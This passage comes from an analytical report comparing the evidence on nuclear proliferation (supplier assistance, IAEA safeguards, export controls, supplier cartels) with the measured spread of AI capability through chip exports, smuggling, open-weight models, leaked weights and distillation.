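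Kroenig explains the Soviet help to China partly by fear of an American attack after the 1958 crisis over Jinmen, but five of the six nuclear agreements came before it.

These findings about suppliers make the effect of help harder to measure. A dangerous enemy gives a state a reason to want the bomb, and may also give a supplier a reason to help that state. In Kroenig's data, states with a long-running rival accounted for about 76% of the country-years with assistance and 27% of those without. States with industrial capacity accounted for about 75% of the country-years with assistance and 23% of those without.

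To address the objection that recipients were simply richer or more threatened, Kroenig paired each country-year in which a state received assistance with an unassisted one that was similar in income, industry, rivalries and the other controls. After matching, 77% of the country-years with help and 74% of those without had a rival. The estimated effect grew to almost 13 times. This answers the objection well, but Kroenig did not match states on how far their weapon work had advanced or how determined their leaders were, and suppliers may well have known both. The model limited to 18 countries with weapon programmes partly addresses this problem, and its estimate is much lower.

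Suppliers' choices could also hide the effect of assistance. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a mathematical model in which help speeds up a weapon programme but also shows the donor how competent the recipient is. The donor can then judge what else to offer in return for restraint. If donors use this knowledge well, the most capable recipients may accept a deal and never build a bomb, which would make the help look less useful to a weapon programme than it was.

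Secrecy affects which transfers researchers know about. Kroenig thinks that secret transfers usually come to light within a few years, so few should be missing from data that end in 2000. Khan's dealings with Iran give reason to doubt this, since he made his offer in 1987 and Western governments broke up his network only in 2003. Historians and inspectors also search hardest where there was a serious weapon programme. If help to failed programmes has gone undetected more often than help to successful ones, the data overstate how often help works.

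### Whether help can slow a programme

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, doubts that assistance helps most recipients much. According to Kroenig's summary, Montgomery argued in 2005 that states which receive assistance will still struggle without the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience. In a later chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, Montgomery argued that assistance can even impede a nuclear programme.

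Assistance could plausibly slow a programme in several ways. Officials may choose a technology because a supplier offers it, even though their own engineers are not ready for it. Engineers may learn less from running an imported machine than from building one, and a programme may lose time waiting for deliveries. China had to produce its own uranium hexafluoride after the promised supply failed to arrive, although the plant that needed the gas probably saved far more time than China lost through the missing delivery.

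China, Israel and Pakistan all took longer to get the bomb than the first four nuclear powers, which seems to support Montgomery. But to show that help slowed them down, we would need to know how long they would have taken without it.

Nine of Kroenig's twelve recipients still had no bomb in 2000, so assistance does not guarantee one. But not all nine were failures. Japan received French help with reprocessing and had no weapon programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Kroenig's estimate for countries with weapon programmes is also evidence that help does not usually slow them, although its confidence interval runs from barely above 1 to about 17. Help may well have harmed some programmes while speeding up others, and an average effect would not show which ones.

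In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery similarly argues that 3-D printing, artificial intelligence and remote sensing, like earlier advances, do not by themselves help or hinder proliferation.

### Whether the data can separate material from know-how

The evidence for a link to the bomb is more consistent for sensitive assistance than for general training or reactors. Kroenig found a positive effect of sensitive assistance in all his main models, and again when he added his variable to the models of two earlier studies. Kroenig and Fuhrmann found opposite effects for reactors. Fuhrmann's result on training has no comparable test by Kroenig, whose reactor variable excludes training. The link for sensitive assistance is better established than the others, but it is not secure because it depends on three successes.

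It is much harder to say which kind of sensitive help matters. Kroenig's list allows a simple count:

| Type of help | Recipients | Had the bomb by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing | 12 | 3 |
| Enrichment | 6 | 2 |
| Weapon design | 3 | 2 |

Design help has the highest success rate, but there are very few cases and the categories overlap. Kroenig lists all twelve recipients as having received help with reprocessing, so there is no group without it for comparison. The three that received designs, Israel, Pakistan and Libya, also received help with making fissile material. According to Kroenig's text, China also supplied Pakistan with uranium enriched for weapons, but his list does not record this separately.

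Even help with a single plant usually combines equipment and know-how. Kroenig notes that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant they had helped with was fully working. A variable for "help with enrichment" therefore covers both the machines and the technicians' experience. Kroenig thinks assistance works in several ways, by providing proven designs, passing on tacit knowledge, saving money and shortening the time in which other governments can apply pressure. His results are consistent with all of these but cannot show how much each contributes.

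Researchers could separate the effect of material from that of know-how if some states had received plants without instruction and others had received instruction without plants. Libya comes close to the first case, since it bought centrifuges that few people there could have operated, and it never built a bomb. The Soviet Union comes close to the second, since it learned the American design from spies and built its own plants. But Kroenig counts only help that a supplier state chose to give, so in his data the Soviet Union built its bomb without help.

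## How controls on material, equipment and knowledge have performed

The statistical studies cannot show whether material or know-how matters more, and governments have tried to control both, along with the equipment for making fissile material. International inspectors account for the material, supplier countries restrict exports of equipment, and governments keep some knowledge secret or limit who may learn it.

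### Accounting for material

Most inspections take place under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that tested a bomb before 1967. China qualified with its 1964 test but did not join until 1992. The five promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return they may use civilian nuclear technology, including enrichment and reprocessing.

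Safeguards are a form of accounting. A state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors check the declaration by counting and weighing, taking samples and reading the operator's records, and they leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. For each facility they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

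The difference between recorded and measured material is rarely exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes and vessels. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain the difference and how large it is relative to a significant quantity. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion.

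This works well at a power reactor, where the fuel comes in large pieces that inspectors can count. It is harder in a plant that handles liquids and powders. If a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the possible error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. With the annual accounts alone, inspectors could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. They therefore take inventory more often at such plants and rely more on cameras and seals.

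A state can also leave a whole facility out of its declaration. Robichaud recounts in Asterisk that in the 1990s the IAEA learned that two NPT members, Romania and North Korea, had secretly separated plutonium and that a third, Iraq, had a covert weapon programme. In response, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but it applies only to states that accept it. About 140 had done so by 2023. Even perfect inspections would leave a legal gap, because a member can openly build enrichment plants and stop just short of a weapon without breaking the rules.

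### Export lists for equipment

In 1974 a committee of supplier countries published a "trigger list" of nuclear goods whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards in the buyer's country. India tested a bomb the same year, using plutonium from an imported reactor. The main suppliers then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which adopted common guidelines in January 1976 and now has 48 member governments.

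The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps one list of goods designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and another of dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools and strong metals. Members added the second list after the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. The guidelines are voluntary, and each member enforces them through its own export licences. Since the early 1990s members have also required buyers of major nuclear goods to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, not only the imported ones.

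Licensing officials can count applications, refusals and declared shipments, but they can't see goods that a country makes itself or buys from a non-member, and they may not notice when a middleman lies about the customer. The Khan network exploited all of these weaknesses. But it also dealt in standard parts, which helped intelligence agencies follow it. Montgomery writes that American and British agencies had penetrated the network so thoroughly that they tracked one shipment for Libya from the factory before stopping the ship in 2003. A control list can be useful even when it fails to block a sale, because investigators can use it to decide which purchases to watch.

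Members have also departed from the rules for political reasons. In 2008, at the United States' urging, the group exempted India from the requirement that recipients accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. China has sold reactors to Pakistan, which does not meet that requirement either.

### Secrecy, teaching and jobs for scientists

Governments classify documents and give clearances to the people who may read them. The United States went furthest in 1946, when Congress passed a law that cut off even Britain and Canada, its wartime partners. Britain still tested a bomb six years later. Classification also failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, who had a clearance, from spying. The Nth Country Experiment showed that it could not protect basic design principles either. It probably works better for manufacturing details, which outsiders cannot easily derive from published physics.

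Some governments also restrict teaching and visits. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran's most sensitive nuclear work. Since 2007 Britain has required many foreign postgraduates to get clearance before studying certain subjects. Officials can count visas and refusals, but they cannot count what students learned or how they later used it. Montiel (2025), in *Intangible Threats*, points out that a transfer of knowledge is hard to track and need happen only once, because the recipient can keep using it and pass it on. He is writing mainly about missiles, but the same is true of a physicist who returns home from a foreign laboratory. Nearly all successful programmes began by sending scientists abroad, often for civilian training, so a rule strict enough to stop them would also have stopped much ordinary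 science.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments tried to keep its weapon scientists from selling their skills. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began paying them for civilian research in 1994. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed about 600 Russian scientists and found that a fifth would consider working for a year in a country such as Iran or North Korea. Those with Western grants were less willing. That suggests the grants helped, although scientists who applied for them may already have been less inclined to go.

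The grants and recipients in these programmes were easier to count than the proliferation they prevented. In 2007 the U.S. Government Accountability Office reviewed projects in a related American programme and found that more than half the scientists paid in them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. The feared exodus of scientists did not happen, but it is hard to say how much the grants contributed, since states seeking nuclear weapons seldom gave important work to foreigners.

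### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argued in 2019 that competition among suppliers explains much of the spread of nuclear weapons. When several countries want to sell reactors or enrichment plants, a buyer can play them off against each other to get better technology, lower prices and weaker safeguards. A supplier that insists on strict conditions loses the contract. Gheorghe calls the great powers "thwarters" because they want to stop this. Their best tool is a cartel, in which suppliers agree on what they will not sell, so the buyer has no alternative supplier.

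A cartel needs the great powers to cooperate, so it is hardest to maintain when several great powers are intense rivals and easiest when there is only one. Gheorghe tested this argument against records of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants.

| Period | Great powers | Predicted control of sales | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, intense rivals | Weak | 7 |
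| 1975–1990 | Two, milder rivals | Strong | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | Very strong | 1 (South Africa gave up its weapons) |

Before the cartel, India could seek help from rival suppliers. Homi Bhabha, who led its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 while the United States was arranging a reactor sale, and Indian officials told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer. India also encouraged Britain, France and Canada to compete. By 1964 it was producing plutonium with a Canadian reactor and a reprocessing plant that an American company had helped to design.

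South Korea tried something similar a few years later, seeking reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. American analysts thought it could have a bomb within ten years. But the United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. It also threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold to South Korea, and Canada threatened to withhold its own. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

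The counts fit Gheorghe's predictions, but the early ones are weak evidence for the market theory because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not buy the material for their first bombs from competing suppliers. China fits the theory even less well. Its only possible supplier of an enrichment plant was the Soviet Union, one of the great powers that the theory predicts will block such sales. Khrushchev's need for Mao's political support explains that sale better than competition does.

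Gheorghe also counts only transfers of whole facilities, not component parts. Iraq and Pakistan bought mostly parts for their enrichment programmes, so some of the decline she records after 1975 may reflect a shift from facilities to parts. The cartel also did not stop every sensitive sale. In 1978, after joining the group, France sold Romania equipment for handling highly radioactive material, which Romania used to separate a little plutonium in 1985.

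Her theory makes a clear prediction, which is unusual in this field. She expects the cartel to weaken and more states to seek the bomb as China and Russia challenge American dominance. She sees Saudi Arabia as an early test, because it wants both reactors and enrichment technology and has several possible suppliers.

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

Kemp argues that by the 1980s the difficulty of making fissile material had largely ceased to be a barrier. He contends that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without any goods on the export lists, and he cites declassified American and British government studies in support. If he is right, control of supply is not the main reason most countries don't have the bomb.

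Kemp therefore wants governments to concentrate on why states want the bomb. He told MIT News that governments should reduce the threats that lead states to seek nuclear weapons, and make acquiring them as shameful as building chemical or biological weapons. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, summarised the proposal as depending less on supply restrictions and making more effort to influence motives.

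But Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all sought centrifuge technology abroad, which is odd if they could have managed without it. Montgomery argues that buying it was often a mistake. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete a centrifuge based on stolen plans, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took an average of two. If so, export controls did not stop Pakistan from developing a simpler machine, but they made its work on the stolen design slower and more conspicuous. Kemp also concedes that technical barriers can add to the difficulties of badly run states such as Libya.

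Robert McNamara's 1963 warning to President Kennedy allows a rough test of whether supply or demand limits proliferation. He named eight countries that might have the bomb within ten years. China and Israel did, India followed in 1974 and South Africa a few years later. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never built one. Japan and West Germany went on to operate their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a shortage of technology cannot explain their restraint. Australia, Japan and West Germany had American protection, but Sweden had no formal alliance, so alliances cannot be the whole explanation either.

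The NPT's effect is harder to judge. Of the four countries that acquired the bomb after the treaty opened for signature, India and Pakistan never joined, South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. No country has carried out its first nuclear test while a member. This may be because the treaty restrained its members, but countries that firmly wanted a bomb also had good reason to stay out. Iraq and Libya both pursued nuclear weapons while they were members.

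Low demand seems to explain more of why so few countries have nuclear weapons, because the countries best able to build them mostly chose not to. Control of supply matters more for a smaller group of countries that wanted a bomb but lacked the industry to build one. The two explanations overlap even in South Korea, which belonged to that group. It began looking for a nuclear option in 1969 because the United States was reducing its military presence abroad, and it gave up partly because it still depended on American money.

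### A model of concealment against detection

AI could help a government hide a weapon programme, for example by replacing some of the specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. It could also help others find the programme by searching satellite images and trade records. Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this contest. They call the difference between the two sides the Relative Advantage Index:

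RAI = P − D

P is the strength of technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, and D is the strength of those that detect it. The index converts into a chance of detection:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detection never falls below 10%, however good concealment becomes. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detection leads by 30 points. P then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because even perfect advice cannot remove the need for material and machinery. D rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, in steps because governments usually improve detection only after a crisis. In the model, states begin 0.05 secret programmes a year, or one every twenty years. In one variant, this rate can rise as much as fourfold once concealment is far ahead.

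The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. In the "large upgrades" columns, governments raise D by 32 points in three early steps and make detection more sensitive to the gap.

| Initial doubling time of P | Normal upgrades | Large upgrades | Normal upgrades, states more tempted | Large upgrades, states more tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
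| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI progresses at a moderate pace. If AI progresses very fast, they think governments would gain more by restricting the technology (for instance, through export controls or limits on access to model weights) or by reducing states' desire for the bomb.

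The inputs are mostly judgements rather than measurements, and Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. Concealment and detection have no units, so the starting values of 20 and 50 express only a belief that detection is ahead. The attempt rate has some historical support. Two new secret programmes, in Iran and Syria, came to light between 1991 and 2024, or 0.06 a year. But that count leaves out undetected programmes, which are the ones the model is about.

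Some of the results also follow from the chosen numbers. With today's 30-point lead, the formula puts the chance of detection above 99.99%, far above the IAEA's 90% target. That is hard to reconcile with how long Iraq's programme went unnoticed. Large upgrades raise D to 82, still well below P's ceiling of 120, so P must eventually overtake D unless governments keep improving detection. Even in the slowest case, P overtakes D about four months after the ten-year period ends, so the near-zero risk in that row depends on where the calculation stops.

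Montgomery doubts that new technology will shift the balance much. He argues that after obtaining a technology, a state must still get it working and fit it into an existing programme, while other governments respond with new controls. Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from earlier nuclear technology because businesses everywhere already use it, so a government can find people who know how to work with it. That would make AI easier to adopt than a centrifuge, but the government would still need engineers who could turn the AI's advice into a working plant.

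## How AI capability spreads, as measured

A developer that wants to catch up with the leading AI companies needs chips and people who know how to use them. It can skip much of the work if it gets hold of a finished model. Governments mostly try to control chips because customs officers can inspect them, unlike know-how. Most of the available measurements are also about chips.

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips. Researchers often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022.

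Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training takes a great deal of compute and adjusts these numbers until the model gives good answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training, though they still need some chips. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which requires access to the other model but not to its weights.

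### American rules on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for the H200, an Nvidia chip that is now two generations old. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, had presumed it would refuse such sales but now considers them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include limiting shipments to China to half the quantity sold to American customers and having an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned.

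Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought the greater danger was that China would overtake the United States in AI if it could buy the chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them over the internet from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which had imported large numbers of American chips. BIS closed most of this loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

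Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At typical efficiency, 750 H100s would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that very few models had reached by early 2025. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent large-scale training, if data centres tell the truth about their customers.

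The rule does not cover the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. It requires licences for most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so nobody can yet measure the rule's effect. BIS claims that renting out chips in this way has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this surprised the industry because BIS had not said so clearly before.

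### Chips sold to China under licence

On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). BIS had by then approved many more chips than had shipped. By 11 May it had cleared 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to committee records described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent got permission for all 150,000 chips it requested, but Alibaba for only 75,000 of about 950,000.

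Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China rose after Kessler's testimony. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold China $2.4 billion of these chips, from the H200's generation. That was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% in the previous quarter. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

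By then Beijing was limiting imports more tightly than Washington was limiting exports. China wants its companies to depend less on American technology. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. They have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the American rules.

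The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In late 2025 a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in China, or just under $40,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Even at half that price, revenue of $2.4 billion would cover only about 120,000 chips. Perhaps Nvidia has not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the sources have exaggerated. Until someone explains the difference, the revenue is the better guide to what China has bought, and the number of chips that have entered the mainland is probably even smaller.

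### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling may have brought China more compute than the H200 licences. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, which is why the range is so wide.

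An earlier estimate by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), also extrapolated from known cases, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The two estimates are compatible, since Epoch's covers a longer period and measures computing power rather than the number of chips.

Trade records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could ordinary bookkeeping, because a customs office may record goods shipped through Hong Kong as exports to Hong Kong.

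Prices suggest that the controls restrict supply. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Sellers offered servers with the banned Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would be unlikely to pay this much if they could easily get chips elsewhere, but the offers show that banned chips are available to buyers who can afford them.

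The amount of compute China rents is less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. About 9 million of these were available to rent, and Chinese customers used only part of them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical "fingerprints" in the weights of leading Chinese open models, which suggest that the developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The fingerprints cannot show where the chips were, so the developers could have used smuggled chips in China or rented ones abroad.

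ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggling, domestic chips and rented access to get about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The next day, a colleague estimated that China's AI industry would need 2.8 million for its known work. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the colleague admitted that his method involved more guesswork, and he wrote after ChinaTalk had published the first figure.

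### China's own chips and the foreigners who helped

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B AI chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most of these were versions that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules.

Output has probably risen a good deal since then. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a forecast by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, projects that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, will increase its capacity from 45,000 advanced wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions a year. But phone chips need the same production lines, and each AI chip also needs fast memory, which China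 has trouble making. The memory shortage may limit output more than SMIC's capacity does.

Some of this industry's skill came from people who had learned it at foreign companies. They are the closest AI counterpart to the Soviet specialists at Lanzhou, because they taught local engineers while working on site.

The best-known is Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who had been a senior researcher at TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker, and then worked for Samsung. He became joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017. In a resignation letter of December 2020, he wrote that his team of more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of chip technology in three years, work he said usually takes more than ten. He ultimately stayed at SMIC. He was defending his record in a boardroom dispute, so his comparison deserves the same caution as the Soviet claim to have saved China 15 years. SMIC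 also relied on imported machines, so it is impossible to say how much of the progress was due to Liang.

Memory chips provide a second example. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged former Samsung employees with passing technology to CXMT, China's main maker of this type of memory. They alleged that one engineer copied out hundreds of production steps by hand before he left. If the allegations are true, CXMT received both written instructions and people who had used them.

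China's hardest problem is lithography, the step that prints circuits onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen by early that year. Some of the engineers worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart components from older machines to learn how to copy them. The prototype could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

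The account relies on anonymous sources, and a prototype is far from a machine that can run day and night in a factory. Still, the project would have been much harder without the former ASML staff, because the machine's parts come from thousands of suppliers, and much of the skill lies in making them work together.

The US government has also tried to remove foreign experts. In October 2022 BIS barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American equipment makers withdrew staff from Chinese factories within days. SMIC still made an advanced phone chip for Huawei that appeared in 2023. The machines and trained local staff had remained, as they had at Lanzhou after Soviet experts left in 1960.

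### How far open models are behind

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of the training without paying for it. The lag between open and closed models therefore shows how long a new capability stays with the companies that developed it. Researchers measure this lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open model matching it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at about four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks). The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in July 2026, but only for cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In late 2024 Epoch had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. The lag has probably shrunk since then, although Epoch changed its method between its two estimates.

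These figures may understate the gap. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, but the count starts only at release. Some developers of open models also train with well-known benchmarks in mind, so their models do better on those tests than in ordinary use.

Equal benchmark scores do not mean equal military usefulness. An army that downloads a model still needs chips to run it for thousands of users, its own data, secure connections to its equipment, and officers who know when to distrust the answers, and benchmarks measure none of these. The institute's cyber tasks come closest to measuring military usefulness, because an attacker could use the same skills, but breaking into a test network is easier than breaking into a defended one.

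It is also hard to tell from the lag how the followers caught up. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable open model, R1, and published a detailed account of how it was trained. DeepSeek's researchers knew from o1 that the approach could work, but they had to find a method for themselves. Copying could equally produce a four-month lag.

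### Leaked and stolen weights

The weights of a very large model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's older models. Neither model was among the most capable of its time.

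There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign government stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, since a thief would keep quiet and the victim might not notice. In the best-documented case of AI espionage, a San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. The stolen files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, information that would help someone train a model but is not a model.

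American export rules no longer cover AI model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It did not apply to open-weight models. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have refused licences except for the United States' close partners. The government never enforced the requirement, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished it, according to the Holland & Knight law firm briefing *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

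### Distillation, publications and staff

Distillation can pass on skills that the original developer spent a lot of time and compute on, such as writing code or working through a problem in steps. A developer copying those skills only has to send the original developer's model many questions and collect the answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. In its published account of R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that its training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but denied collecting them on purpose. In April 2026, after a classified briefing, two House committee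 chairmen accused China of "smuggling, distillation, and remote access" in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), but did not publish any evidence.

The American companies can see who uses their services, so they may well be right about the accounts. But they compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders have not been able to check their records. It is also unclear from the number of exchanges how much the copying helped. If each contained about 1,000 words, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion words, roughly a thousandth of what a large model learns from in its first stage of training. But a small amount of good material can matter a great deal in the later stages, and only the developers know how they used it.

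Much know-how also spreads openly. Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. American companies have since become more secretive, while DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have described their methods in detail in papers that anyone can use, including Americans.

The spread of know-how through staff moves is harder to measure, because a change of employer does not show what knowledge someone took with them. Researchers move frequently between the American companies, and a few have moved to China. Tencent, for example, appointed the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu as its chief AI scientist in 2025. But China now trains most of its own specialists. A study published by the Hoover Institution in 2025 found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked abroad, while about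 a quarter had spent time in the United States.

### How quickly a developer with less compute can catch up

Better methods reduce the compute needed for any given level of capability, so a developer with fewer chips can reach that level later. Suppose a follower has one tenth of the leader's compute. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, it has fallen by a factor of aᵗ after t years. The follower catches up with the leader's original level when aᵗ = 10, which gives:

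t = ln(10) / ln(a)

Estimates of *a* differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of roughly 3 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives a catch-up time of 1.4 to 3.9 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) used a broader measure of capability and found faster progress, in line with a factor of about 6. The highest estimate, a factor of 16 to 60, comes from a 2025 forum post by Aaron Scher, who looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

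| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | Catch-up time if the follower's compute stays the same | Catch-up time if it grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

The formula assumes that the follower never gets more chips, and the last column drops that assumption. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the follower's compute grew at that rate, the delay t would be given by (2.5a)ᵗ = 10. Export controls are meant to prevent this growth, and if the lower estimates of a are right, they could roughly double the delay.

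The formula also leaves out the leader's progress. By the time the follower reaches the leader's old level, the leader has moved on, so a gap remains. And it assumes that the follower learns about every improvement and benefits from it fully. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale, which would make small developers slower to catch up than the table suggests. Distillation makes them faster. It may also have inflated Scher's estimate, because learning from a better model makes a developer's methods look more efficient than they are.

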